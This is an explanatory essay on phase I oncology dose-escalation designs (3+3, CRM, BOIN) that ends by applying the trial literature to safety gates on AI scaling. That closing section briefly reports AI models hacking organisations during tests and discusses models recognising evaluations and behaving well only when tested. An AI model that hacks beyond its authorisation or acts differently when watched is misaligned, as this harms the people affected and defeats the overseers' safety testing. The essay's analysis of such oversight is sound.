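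Oron and Hoff trace the variation to always giving the dose that currently looks best. After a few patients, each new result shifts the estimates too little to change the dose, even though the estimates are still imprecise. In their simulations, 80 to 90 percent of CRM trials had given the same dose to five pairs of patients in a row by the twelfth pair. Settling early did not indicate that a trial had found the right dose, so investigators who stop a trial because the dose has stopped changing may end up with the wrong one.

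The order in which patients join matters because it determines which doses they receive. In the model with three values of θ, suppose that six patients have had no DLTs at doses 1 and 2. Of the next six, two can't tolerate dose 3 or dose 4, and the other four can tolerate both. If the two sensitive patients are in the first group of three, the estimate at dose 3 rises to 0.30 and the trial stays there, so all six patients receive dose 3. If they are in the second group, the first group has no DLTs and the trial moves up to dose 4. The second group then has two DLTs, and the trial returns to dose 3, which only three of the six patients have received.

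This is a weakness of the CRM but hardly an argument for the 3+3, which Oron and Hoff consider poor at finding the MTD and left out of these simulations. In this example, the order of patients changes how the CRM allocates them to doses, but it also changes which dose the 3+3 recommends. With the same six patients, an escalation-only 3+3 trial recommends dose 2 if the sensitive patients come first and dose 3 if they come second.

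### Who chooses the scenarios

Statisticians who propose a new design usually choose the scenarios used to test it. Liu and colleagues took their 42 scenarios, with small changes, from a 2013 paper by Ji and Wang, two of the three people who designed the i3+3. That paper had promoted mTPI, an earlier design of Ji's. Liu's team considered testing the i3+3 on 1,000 random scenarios but didn't, reasonably expecting results similar to those for mTPI and its successor because the designs make very similar decisions.

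The same caution applies to critics of the CRM. Oron and Hoff had already published work on up-and-down designs. Their six fixed scenarios all had an unambiguous MTD, and they acknowledge that leaving out harder cases makes the success rates somewhat optimistic.

Scenarios that balance the position of the MTD can still be a strange test if neighboring doses have similar toxicity rates. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* compares a new design with six others, including the CRM and the 3+3, in 15 scenarios with five doses. The MTD takes each of the five positions once for each of three targets, which is fairer than placing it mostly at the top. But in the ten scenarios with targets of 0.20 and 0.25, the dose nearest to the MTD has a true toxicity rate only four or five percentage points away. In one scenario with a target of 0.20 and rates of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25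 and 0.30, an escalation-only 3+3 selects the MTD in 21 percent of trials, but it selects a dose within five points of the target in 58 percent.

Tuning can bias a comparison further. According to Hinsley's 2026 article, statisticians choose a design by simulating it, refining it if the results are unacceptable, and simulating it again. This is sensible preparation for a real trial, but in a published comparison, analysts can adjust the CRM's skeleton, prior and several safety rules until it does well in the chosen scenarios, while the 3+3 has almost nothing to adjust. A fair test would use new scenarios after the tuning was finished.

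Randomly generated curves provide such scenarios, because a computer draws a new set of rising DLT rates for every simulated trial and no design can benefit from a few convenient curves. Oron and Hoff selected their random curves so that most doses were the MTD about equally often. Analysts still have to decide how to draw the rates. If they drew five numbers between 0 and 1 and sorted them, neighbouring doses would differ by 17 percentage points on average, which would make the MTD much easier to find than in most of the scenarios above.

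On these random curves, the choice of design made very little difference. With seven doses, the CRM found the MTD in 53 percent of trials, and the interval design and the up-and-down rule each did so in 51 percent. With four doses, the CRM found it in 75 percent of trials, the interval design in 78 percent, and the up-and-down rule in 77 percent. Oron and Hoff traced the CRM's small deficit to its skeleton, which jumped from 0.40 at dose 3 to 0.80 at dose 4. Changing the last value to 0.60 and adjusting the prior raised the CRM's success rate by two percentage points.

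The number of doses mattered far more, with a difference of more than 20 points between the two ladders. Oron and Hoff advise investigators to plan for at least five or six patients per dose, and not to expect better than even odds of finding the MTD with about 20 patients and six or more doses. A shorter ladder makes the right dose easier to pick, but they add that it doesn't give investigators more information about the drug. A trial that misses by one level also ends up further from the target.

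## What completed trials show

Completed trials measure toxicity in real patients, so an analyst can't choose a dose-toxicity curve that favors one design. But the true MTD remains unknown, so reviewers can't calculate how often these trials found the right dose. Reviewers can compare how long the trials took, how many patients and DLTs they had, and what share of patients received less than the recommended phase II dose, the dose investigators chose for efficacy testing.

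That share understates underdosing when a design stops too early. Suppose a 3+3 trial on the invented five-dose ladder treats three patients at each of the first three doses, has two DLTs at dose 3 and recommends dose 2. Six of the nine patients received less than the true MTD, which is dose 3, but only three received less than the recommended dose. A reviewer who doesn't know the true rates would report that 33 percent of patients were underdosed, when the real figure is 67 percent.

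### Comparisons of published trials

The most direct comparison, published in 2016, covers 172 trials of targeted cancer drugs that had appeared over the preceding two years.

| | Model-based trials | Rule-based trials | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated below the recommended dose | 31% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Patients with a DLT | 13% | 14% | – |
| Duration | 26 months | 36 months | 0.25 |

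The differences in underdosing and duration were not statistically significant. If the two kinds of design did not differ on either measure, chance alone would produce a gap in duration of ten months or more in a quarter of such comparisons, and a gap in underdosing at least as large as the one observed in nearly three-quarters.

Only about 11 of the 172 trials used a model, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference or produced a false one. If the p-value for duration came from an ordinary comparison of averages, the 95 percent interval would run from 27 months saved to 7 months lost. The review still called the gap clinically relevant and cited it as a reason to use models more widely. The similar DLT rates are mildly reassuring about safety, but with so few model-based trials, a moderate difference is still possible.

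An earlier review suggests the opposite about underdosing. In *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*, Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues (2012) collected 84 first-in-human trials that tested targeted drugs and reached an MTD. The table leaves out two trials, one that used another design and one that didn't specify its own. The MTD is the one each trial declared.

| | 3+3 | Accelerated titration | Modified CRM |
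|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 41 | 35 | 6 |
| Patients per trial (mean) | 44 | 41 | 38 |
| Patients below the MTD (mean) | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| Patients above the MTD (mean) | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Dose levels explored (median) | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| MTD divided by starting dose (mean) | 9 | 22 | 30 |

The CRM trials treated about 60 percent of their patients below the MTD, compared with 45 percent in the 3+3 trials, but they started much further below the MTD and had more dose levels to go through. For each level explored, the CRM trials treated about 2.3 patients below the MTD, and the 3+3 trials treated about 3.3. This suggests that the CRM trials escalated more efficiently, although six trials are too few to establish it.

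The CRM trials treated fewer than half as many patients above the MTD as the 3+3 trials did. Most simulations of cautious versions of the CRM also found less overdosing, at least as a share of patients. However, one 3+3 trial in the review treated 40 patients above its MTD, far more than the counting rule would normally allow. In a few trials, investigators later lowered the MTD because of late side effects, so patients treated at the original MTD counted as overdosed.

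Other reviews cover a single design, without a comparison group. *Design and results of phase I cancer clinical trials* (1996) covers 23 trials at MD Anderson that all used the standard method of treating groups at rising doses. Of the 610 patients, 26 percent received a dose within 10 percent of the one their trial recommended. Another 35 percent received less than half the recommended dose or joined a trial that never recommended one. Only 19 patients, or 3 percent, responded to treatment.

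In the MD Anderson trials where bone marrow damage limited the dose, the estimated chance of serious marrow damage at the recommended dose ranged from 23 to 66 percent. The standard method therefore doesn't always lead to an overly cautious dose, though serious marrow damage may not have met every trial's definition of a DLT.

In *Adaptive dose-finding studies*, Iasonos and O'Quigley reviewed 53 trials published from 2003 to 2013 that used the CRM or a related model. On average, 39 percent of patients received the estimated MTD, and 74 percent received that dose or one next to it. The average DLT rate was 18 percent overall and 36 percent at doses above the MTD. These figures look better than MD Anderson's, but the trials came from a later period, tested other drugs and used a different definition of being near the right dose.

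More recent reviews don't settle the question. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* covers 256 trials from 2020 to 2022. About 74 percent of its dose-escalation trials used the 3+3, and about 10 percent used a model-based design. DLT rates differed significantly between designs, but the review cautions against a simple comparison because CRM trials usually accept a higher DLT rate than 3+3 trials do. It also concludes that the 3+3 has worked well in practice, but its data can't show this without a measure of whether the recommended doses were right. The 2026 review *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* covers proposed methods rather than trial results, and reports that model-based designs are still rarely used.

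### Why trials with different designs differ anyway

Simulations test both designs on the same patients and drug, but in real trials investigators choose a design for a particular drug, and their reasons for choosing it can also affect the results. Le Tourneau and colleagues suspect that investigators prefer faster designs when animal studies suggest a wide gap between effective and harmful doses. A drug with such a gap may cause fewer DLTs and need more dose levels under any design.

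The sponsor and the hospital may also explain some of the difference between designs. In the 2020 to 2022 review, 64 percent of industry trials and 48 percent of academic trials enrolled more than 20 patients, and industry trials more often ran at several sites. Using several sites can speed up recruitment, but opening and coordinating them takes time. The choice of design didn't differ significantly by sponsor, which makes the sponsor a less likely explanation. But a hospital with statisticians who can run a CRM trial may also be better at recruiting patients and recording side effects.

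Completed trials don't always follow their stated design. Of 34 randomly sampled 3+3 trials that had reached an MTD and reported their toxicity data, six departed from the rule and four added a dose after starting. Investigators also treat groups larger or smaller than planned. *Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics* simulated other designs with group sizes drawn from real trials, but the 3+3 only with groups of three. The 3+3 rule has no instruction for a group of four in which one patient has a DLT. A poor result in a completed trial may therefore be due as much to the investigators' improvisation as to the rule.

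### How long a trial takes

Completed trials give the least information about duration. Of the 84 trials that Le Tourneau and colleagues reviewed, only 20 reported it, and none of those used the CRM. Two comparisons from the 1990s had conflicting results on whether the CRM saves time, and the one from San Antonio found that it didn't.

One possible explanation is how quickly patients joined. In simulations by Iasonos and colleagues, this affected which design finished first. As a simplified example, suppose investigators observe each patient for one month before choosing the next dose, and patients who arrive in the meantime can wait. A 3+3 trial starts three patients together and can observe them all in the same month, while a CRM trial that treats one patient at a time needs at least three months for three patients, however many are waiting.

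| Patients joining per month | 3+3 with 18 patients | 3+3 with 27 patients | CRM with 20 patients, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | 27 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 9 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 9 months | 20 months |

The trial that needs fewer patients finishes sooner when patients are scarce, but the one that observes several at once finishes sooner when they are plentiful. A CRM trial that enrolls patients in groups of three takes as long as a 3+3 trial of the same size, so much of the difference in duration comes from the grouping rather than the model.

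The ten-month gap in the 172-trial comparison could therefore reflect how fast patients joined, how many the investigators treated at a time, or how long they spent treating extra patients after escalation. Trials that last two or three years probably also include many delays that no dose-escalation design controls.

### Running a new design on old data

An analyst can remove differences between drugs by applying several designs to the results of the same trial. Silva, Yap and colleagues (2021), in *Would the Recommended Dose Have Been Different Using Novel Dose-Finding Designs?*, randomly sampled 60 published trials and kept 22 that had followed the 3+3, reached an MTD and reported enough data. They first fitted the CRM and BOIN to the published results, with a target of 25 percent. The CRM dose matched the published dose in 12 trials, was one level higher in nine and was one level lower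 in one. The BOIN dose matched in 14 and was one level higher in eight.

In five of the eight cases where BOIN disagreed with the 3+3, no patients had a DLT at the published dose and two of six had one at the dose above. The designs disagreed over the same results in the earlier worked example, because only the 3+3 automatically rejects a dose when two of six patients have DLTs. Silva and colleagues credit the newer designs with choosing doses whose DLT rates were closer to the target, but those designs are built to choose doses that way. Two DLTs in six patients are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 4 to 78 percent, so the data can't show which dose was better.

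The target also matters a great deal. With a target of 30 percent, the CRM chose a higher dose than the published dose in 16 of the 22 trials, compared with nine for BOIN. In one trial, the CRM chose a dose that had caused DLTs in both patients who received it. Silva and colleagues recommend a target of 25 percent for the CRM because a 30 percent target leads it to select overly toxic doses more often.

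Silva and colleagues then asked what would have happened if investigators had used the newer designs from the first patient. This is harder to determine, because a CRM trial may give ten patients a dose that only three received in the original trial. The researchers used the real outcomes at each dose until these ran out, then simulated new patients whose chance of a DLT equalled the observed rate at that dose, adjusted where necessary so that the rate never fell as the dose rose. They repeated this 1,000 times for each trial.

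On average, about half of the outcomes had to be generated for the CRM, which started at the middle dose, and about a quarter for BOIN, which started at the lowest. The newer designs usually recommended one dose level higher than the 3+3 in eight of the 22 trials and the same level in the other 14. But if none of three real patients had a DLT at a dose, in most cases no generated patient at that dose would have one either, even though the true rate could be as high as 63 percent. Repeating the calculation 1,000 times doesn't correct for the small number of real patients.

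Patients whom Silva and colleagues left out of the re-analysis provide a better check. Eight of the 22 trials had treated an expansion cohort, a group of extra patients who receive the recommended dose after escalation ends. Of the 79 patients in these cohorts, four (5 percent) had a DLT. The 95 percent interval is roughly 1 to 12 percent, assuming the rate was the same in all eight trials. These patients played no part in the original choice of dose, so the low rate is evidence that the 3+3 often recommends doses with DLT rates well below a 25 percent target.

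The next dose up would not necessarily have been acceptable. In three of the eight trials, both patients who received that dose had DLTs. The dose ladder may have had no dose close to the target. Some investigators may also have lowered the MTD when an expansion cohort went badly, in which case the published MTD would be the safer dose.

### The AZD3514 data

The trial of AZD3514, a prostate cancer drug, produced unusually complete data, so a re-analysis needed only data from real patients. No patient had a DLT, as the protocol defined it, below the highest dose, so investigators kept doubling the dose even though nausea and vomiting were becoming hard to tolerate. In *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology*, James, Symeonides and colleagues (2016) later counted moderate or worse nausea or vomiting as a DLT. Under that definition, 0 of 6, 0 of 6, 1 of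 6, 3 of 6 and 4 of 4 patients had DLTs at five successive doses, which made the third dose the MTD.

Every design found that dose, but with different numbers of patients.

| Design | Total patients | Below the MTD | Above the MTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| CRM, starting in pairs, best skeleton | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| CRM, starting in pairs, "conservative" skeleton | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| CRM, starting in pairs, four other skeletons | 15 | 4 | 5 |
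| CRM, starting in threes, "conservative" skeleton | 17 | 6 | 5 |

With the conservative skeleton, starting in threes instead of pairs raised the total from 12 patients to 17, only one fewer than the 3+3 needed, so most of the saving in this example came from starting in pairs. The saving was also partly due to luck. The 3+3 trial needed six patients at the fourth dose because only one of the first three had a DLT. In half of the possible orders of those six patients, at least two of the first three would have had a DLT, and the 3+3 would have finished with 15 patients.

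One set of patients can't show how often a design would succeed, so James and colleagues followed up in 2021 with simulations based on AZD3514 and three other drugs. They treated the observed DLT rates as the true ones and defined the MTD as the highest dose with a rate of at most 33 percent. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of 1,000 simulated trials that found the MTD.

| Drug | Assumed true DLT rates | 3+3 | CRM, lowest to highest of six skeletons |
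|---|---|---|---|
| AZD3514 | 0, 0, 0.17, 0.50, 1.00 | 64.9 | 34.8 to 71.7 |
| AZD1208 | 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.67 | 50.5 | 66.8 to 98.5 |
| AZD1480 | 0, 0.20, 0.20, 0.67, 0.67 | 45.5 | 51.0 to 68.4 |
| AZD4877 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.00 | 100 | 100 |

The CRM beat the 3+3 with all six skeletons for AZD1208 and AZD1480, but with only two of the six for AZD3514. Averaged over the four drugs, the 3+3 chose too low a dose in 32 percent of trials and too high a dose in 2 percent. The CRM chose too low a dose in 4 to 17 percent and too high a dose in 8 to 24 percent, depending on the skeleton. On these curves, the dose above the MTD causes DLTs in at least half of patients, so the CRM's errors on the high side would be serious.

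The DLT rates assumed in the simulations are much less certain than they look. For AZD4877, two patients took the highest dose and both had DLTs, so every simulated patient at that dose has one, and no design can miss that the dose is too toxic. For AZD1480, neither of the two patients at the highest dose had a DLT, but James and colleagues set the rate there to 0.67 because two of three patients at the dose below had DLTs. A curve based on a real drug is more plausible than an invented one, but with two to six patients per dose it is still largely a guess.

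### Extra patients at the recommended dose

Expansion cohorts could correct a poor recommendation, but only if investigators use the new results to reconsider the dose. In *A Statistical Evaluation of Dose Expansion Cohorts in Phase I Clinical Trials*, Boonstra, Shen and colleagues (2015) note that protocols don't always explain whether or how investigators will do this. In their simulations, re-analysing all the data after an expansion cohort made both the 3+3 and the CRM more accurate. Using the additional patients to run a larger CRM trial from the start worked better still.

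The worked example in the CRM section, where two of six patients had DLTs at dose 3 and nobody had one at any other dose, shows a likely reason. Suppose that a 3+3 trial returns to dose 2, none of three more patients has a DLT, and dose 2 is recommended. Another 12 patients then receive it in an expansion cohort, and one has a DLT. Refitting the three-value model gives estimated DLT risks of 0.11 at dose 2 and 0.24 at dose 3, so with a target of 0.25 the re-analysis moves the recommendation up to dose 3.

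That corrects the dose for later trials, but by then 15 patients have received a weak dose, and the new recommendation is still based on six patients at dose 3. A CRM trial would have stayed at dose 3 after the first 12 patients and probably treated most of the other 15 there. Those patients would have received the better dose, and their results would have tested it directly.

Re-analysis can still give the wrong MTD. *Design considerations for dose-expansion cohorts in phase I trials* reports that the revised MTD matched the true one 30 percent of the time and was within one dose level of it 80 percent of the time.

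A liver cancer trial described in *Early phase clinical trials in oncology* shows the risk of committing to a large expansion too early. The investigators tested three doses under the 3+3 rule, and none of the 12 patients had a DLT. They declared the highest dose, 0.75 mg/kg, the MTD and planned to give it to 31 more people. After two patients developed a life-threatening shortage of platelets, the investigators lowered the MTD to 0.60 mg/kg. By then, 16 patients had already started treatment and needed dose reductions in later cycles. Only four new patients joined at 0.60 mg/kg, so the expansion revealed little about the dose the trial finally recommended.

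## What the comparison implies for fixed thresholds and forecasts as gates on AI scaling

Like investigators in a dose-finding trial, an AI developer that trains successively larger models doesn't know at which step the risk becomes unacceptable. Before each step, it has to decide whether the results so far justify continuing. Much of what simulations have taught statisticians about writing rules for this decision also applies to AI, but the accuracy figures don't, because they come from trials in which failures are frequent and investigators can tolerate them.

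### Earlier comparisons with drug development

A few writers have compared AI development with drug development, though not with dose escalation. *AI Governance & Regulatory Compliance Resource*, an anonymous website, describes the FDA's sequence of Phase I to IV trials as a responsible scaling framework. The blogger mxschons, in *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, compares the industries more broadly, including what drug companies spend on safety evaluation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that allied governments and companies scale up training runs in stages, but its model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, which built increasingly large particle accelerators. *TrialDesignBench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead applies AI to trial design. It asked five language models to choose designs for 617 early cancer trials,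 and none matched the reference designs.

None of these works compares gates on AI scaling with the 3+3 or the CRM, so the comparison below is a new inference from the trial literature. No experiment supports it.

### How the parts correspond

| Phase I trial | AI scaling | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Training compute, or a measure of capability | Better training methods can raise capability without more compute |
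| Patient | One test or one use of a model | Tests of the same model are not independent |
| DLT | A failed safety test or an incident | Serious incidents are rare and may be irreversible |
| MTD | The most capable model that current safeguards keep acceptably safe | The limit moves when safeguards improve |
| Skeleton | A forecast made before the next model exists | The shape of the curve is unknown |
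| 3+3 design | Fixed-threshold gate | Some thresholds require judgement |
| CRM | Model-based gate | Developers rarely publish a formula |

Under a fixed-threshold gate, the developer may take the next scaling step unless a test result at the current step crosses a preset threshold. Under a model-based gate, the developer fits a forecast to the results from all earlier steps and continues only if the forecast is acceptable.

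Incidents in 2026 suggest what an AI version of a DLT might be. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several. For example, OpenAI announced in July that its AI had hacked the startup Hugging Face, and Google reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test of its cyber capabilities.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that most of these policies set thresholds at dangerous levels of capability and compare test results with them. A model that crosses such a threshold may be able to cause serious harm, but it hasn't necessarily done so. The equivalent in a trial would be to stop raising the dose when a blood test shows a change that tends to come before serious side effects. This is a sensible departure from the 3+3, which usually has to cause two DLTs above the MTD to find it, because the equivalent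 in AI scaling would be two disasters.

### Gates that developers have used

The early policies were the closest to the 3+3. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a history of the changes since then. At first the company used tests specified in advance, repeated them every three months, and aimed for a sixfold buffer in scale between the model it had tested and a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. (Effective compute also counts improvements in training methods.)

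In October 2024 Anthropic changed its testing interval to a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements made after the initial training, having found that the three-month deadline left teams too little time for thorough testing. A fourfold step is large compared with those in a phase I trial, where investigators usually raise the later doses by about a third at a time and would need almost five steps to quadruple the dose. The units differ, though, and four times the compute may add only a little capability. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues for smaller steps. One ability, learning from examples in a prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so the post says the risk could conceivably change within a threefold increase or less.

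Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer in 2024. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, because its methods couldn't predict confidently how a larger model would perform. It adds that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future. The original rule depended on a forecast that the company didn't know how to make, even though it looked like a fixed threshold.

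The same revision dropped the prespecified tests and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026.

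Version 3.4, the latest revision listed, keeps the thresholds, but they no longer stop the company automatically. For each one, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. It promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving highly capable models: when it has a significant lead over competitors, and when every relevant competitor has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. It remains free to pause in other cases.

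One threshold in version 3.4, for AI that automates AI research, depends on a trend. One way to cross it is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the expected rate, and twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, the threshold would be growth of about 81-fold. Automation must also be a plausible cause, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That sounds close to the threshold but doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it, because the threshold concerns capabilities as a whole and a baseline without much help from AI.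 According to the policy's changelog, this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI has kept named thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, including one for "Critical" capability in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet that threshold. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Using small runs to decide about a large one resembles a model-based gate, although OpenAI seems to have relied on judgement rather than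 a fitted curve.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, but OpenAI treats full safety cases as a distant goal. Its guidelines also include some fixed stops. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, these include limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested, and monitors that automatically pause a run after a serious alert.

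Since October, both companies have moved back towards fixed thresholds, at least in their proposals for the industry. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a series of capability thresholds and would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model from November to January. No particular incident or security concern prompted the delay, so neither a fixed threshold nor a forecast triggered it.

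### What carries over

Like the 3+3, a gate that uses only the latest result discards the information in earlier ones. Suppose two developers each run 100 safety tests at every scale, and neither has a failure at the latest scale. The first also had no failures at the two previous scales, while the second had three at each. A fixed-threshold gate would let both continue, though most people would worry more about the second.

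However, the second developer may have fixed the fault. Investigators in a phase I trial don't change the drug between doses, so a DLT at dose 2 remains relevant at dose 3. AI developers retrain their models and rebuild their safeguards between steps, so a forecast could be too pessimistic if it gave old failures full weight, or too optimistic if it gave full weight to clean results from an earlier, very different model.

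Developers can probably get part of the CRM's advantage without a forecast by setting a target, as mTPI and BOIN did in the simulations. A developer could state the failure rate it would accept and keep testing at the present scale until the results were clear enough.

A gate implies a risk target even if nobody has stated one. Suppose a developer continues scaling only if a model passes all n independent tests. If the true failure rate per test is p, the chance of continuing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows what different values of n imply.

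| Clean tests required | Failure rate with an even chance of passing | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Highest rate still plausible after passing (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7% | 90% | 26% |
| 30 | 2.3% | 74% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 37% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 5% | 1.0% |

If a developer requires 30 clean tests, a model that fails one test in 44 has about a 50% chance of passing, even though the developer may never have discussed what risk it accepts.

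The spacing of the tests also affects how strict a gate is. A developer scaling from one unit of compute to 100 needs seven rounds of tests if it tests at every doubling, but four if it tests at every fourfold increase. If each round has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 52 percent with seven rounds and 34 percent with four. Smaller steps make it less likely that a danger appears between tests, but also cause more needless stops. Adding doses to the ladder has the same effect in the 3+3.

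Developers can simulate a gate before they adopt it, as statisticians do with a trial design. They would assume several ways risk might grow with scale, including sudden jumps, and count how often the gate stops scaling too early or too late. The simulation needs a written decision rule. A requirement for a "strong argument" can't be simulated, because the outcome depends on who judges the argument. The nearest substitute might be to give reviewers safety cases with deliberate flaws and count how many they accept.

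### Three hundred clean tests

The last row of the table follows from a short calculation. To rule out a failure rate of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, a clean result has to be so unlikely at that rate that it would occur at most 5 percent of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

The developer therefore needs 299 tests with no failures. If one test fails, the developer needs 473 tests in total to support the same claim. By comparison, a 3+3 trial can move up a dose after three patients without a DLT. That result is consistent with any DLT rate up to 63 percent.

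For many AI risks, a 1 percent rate would be far too high. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests, and ruling out 1 in a million takes about 3 million. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. If each hack came from a single run, the rate was about 1 in 47,000, and a sample of 300 runs would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including one.

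The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 300 tests are ten slightly reworded versions of each of 30 tasks, and a model always passes or fails all ten versions together, the developer effectively has 30 tests. If the model passed them all, its failure rate could still be 9.5 percent.

### What does not carry over

Patients in a trial are exchangeable, meaning that before treatment the investigators have no reason to expect one to react differently from another. Each patient is also a separate person, so one patient's DLT doesn't cause the next. Tests of an AI model all involve the same model, which may have a flaw that none of them triggers. The model may also behave differently in a test than in use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when developers are evaluating them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI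 Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, developers could learn little from thousands of clean results about how it behaves elsewhere.

The CRM also relies on frequent failures to update its estimates. With a target of 25 percent, investigators see several DLTs in a trial of 20 patients. A gate with a target failure rate of 1 percent would provide much less information. For example, a gate might use the CRM's power formula with guessed failure rates of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 at three successive scales. The failure rate at the third scale is 1 in 100 if θ is 1, and 1 in 10,000 if θ is 2. After 20 clean tests at each of the first two scales, the likelihood is 0.92 for θ = 1 and 1.00 for θ = 2. The data hardly distinguish the two failure rates, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the prior. Even after 300 clean tests at each of those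 scales, the likelihoods are 0.30 and 1.00, which is still weak evidence.

Many AI forecasts avoid this problem by using a continuous measure of capability, which gives useful information at every scale even when nothing has gone wrong. But the developer then needs to know how the measure relates to harm. In a trial, investigators can at least assume that the DLT rate rises with the dose.

AI developers can precisely measure their equivalent of a dose, but they know much less than trial investigators about which side effects to look for. In November 2026, Pachocki suggested that AI companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). The logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8. Pachocki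 said that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. He expects more to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

Perplexity isn't a complete measure of the dose either. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the progress came from later stages of training. A gate based on perplexity alone would have treated those models as nearly the same step. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, and also that scores from different companies are hard to compare and that small improvements near the unknown lowest possible score may bring larger gains in capability.

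The biggest difference between dose finding and AI scaling is that some AI failures might be irreversible. Statisticians judge a trial design by its average performance over thousands of simulated trials, and even the CRM often names the wrong dose. This is tolerable in medicine because investigators can lower the dose later, and one bad trial doesn't prevent the next. But later successes couldn't offset a failure that permanently removed human control over AI. If each scaling step carried a 1 percent chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one in 20 steps would be 18 percent. A gate for this kind of risk should therefore be judged mainly by its worst plausible outcome rather than by how often it decides correctly.

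The 3+3 tends to stop too early, which can mean losing a useful drug. But an AI developer that stops too early can usually start again once it has more evidence or better safeguards. The CRM's main advantage in the simulations, that it less often recommends too low a dose, is therefore worth less for AI when the danger is irreversible.

Stopping still has drawbacks, especially if only one developer stops. Investigators who pause a trial don't have to worry that a rival will give the next dose to the same patients. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Amodei called even a six-week delay substantial, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is a good reason to apply gates to all the leading developers together, but it doesn't show that any particular threshold is too strict.

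### A forecast that two models overtook

A forecast from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, shows how a model-based gate might perform. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which the institute published in May 2026, describes how it estimates an AI model's time horizon for hacking tasks. The time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes. The institute then fits an exponential curve to the best models' time horizons over time.

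In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. The next two models it reported on, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

The February estimate had seemed stable because leaving out any one model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this check tests only whether a single past model dominates the fit and can't show that the next model will follow the curve. The CRM has the same weakness when its skeleton has the wrong shape.

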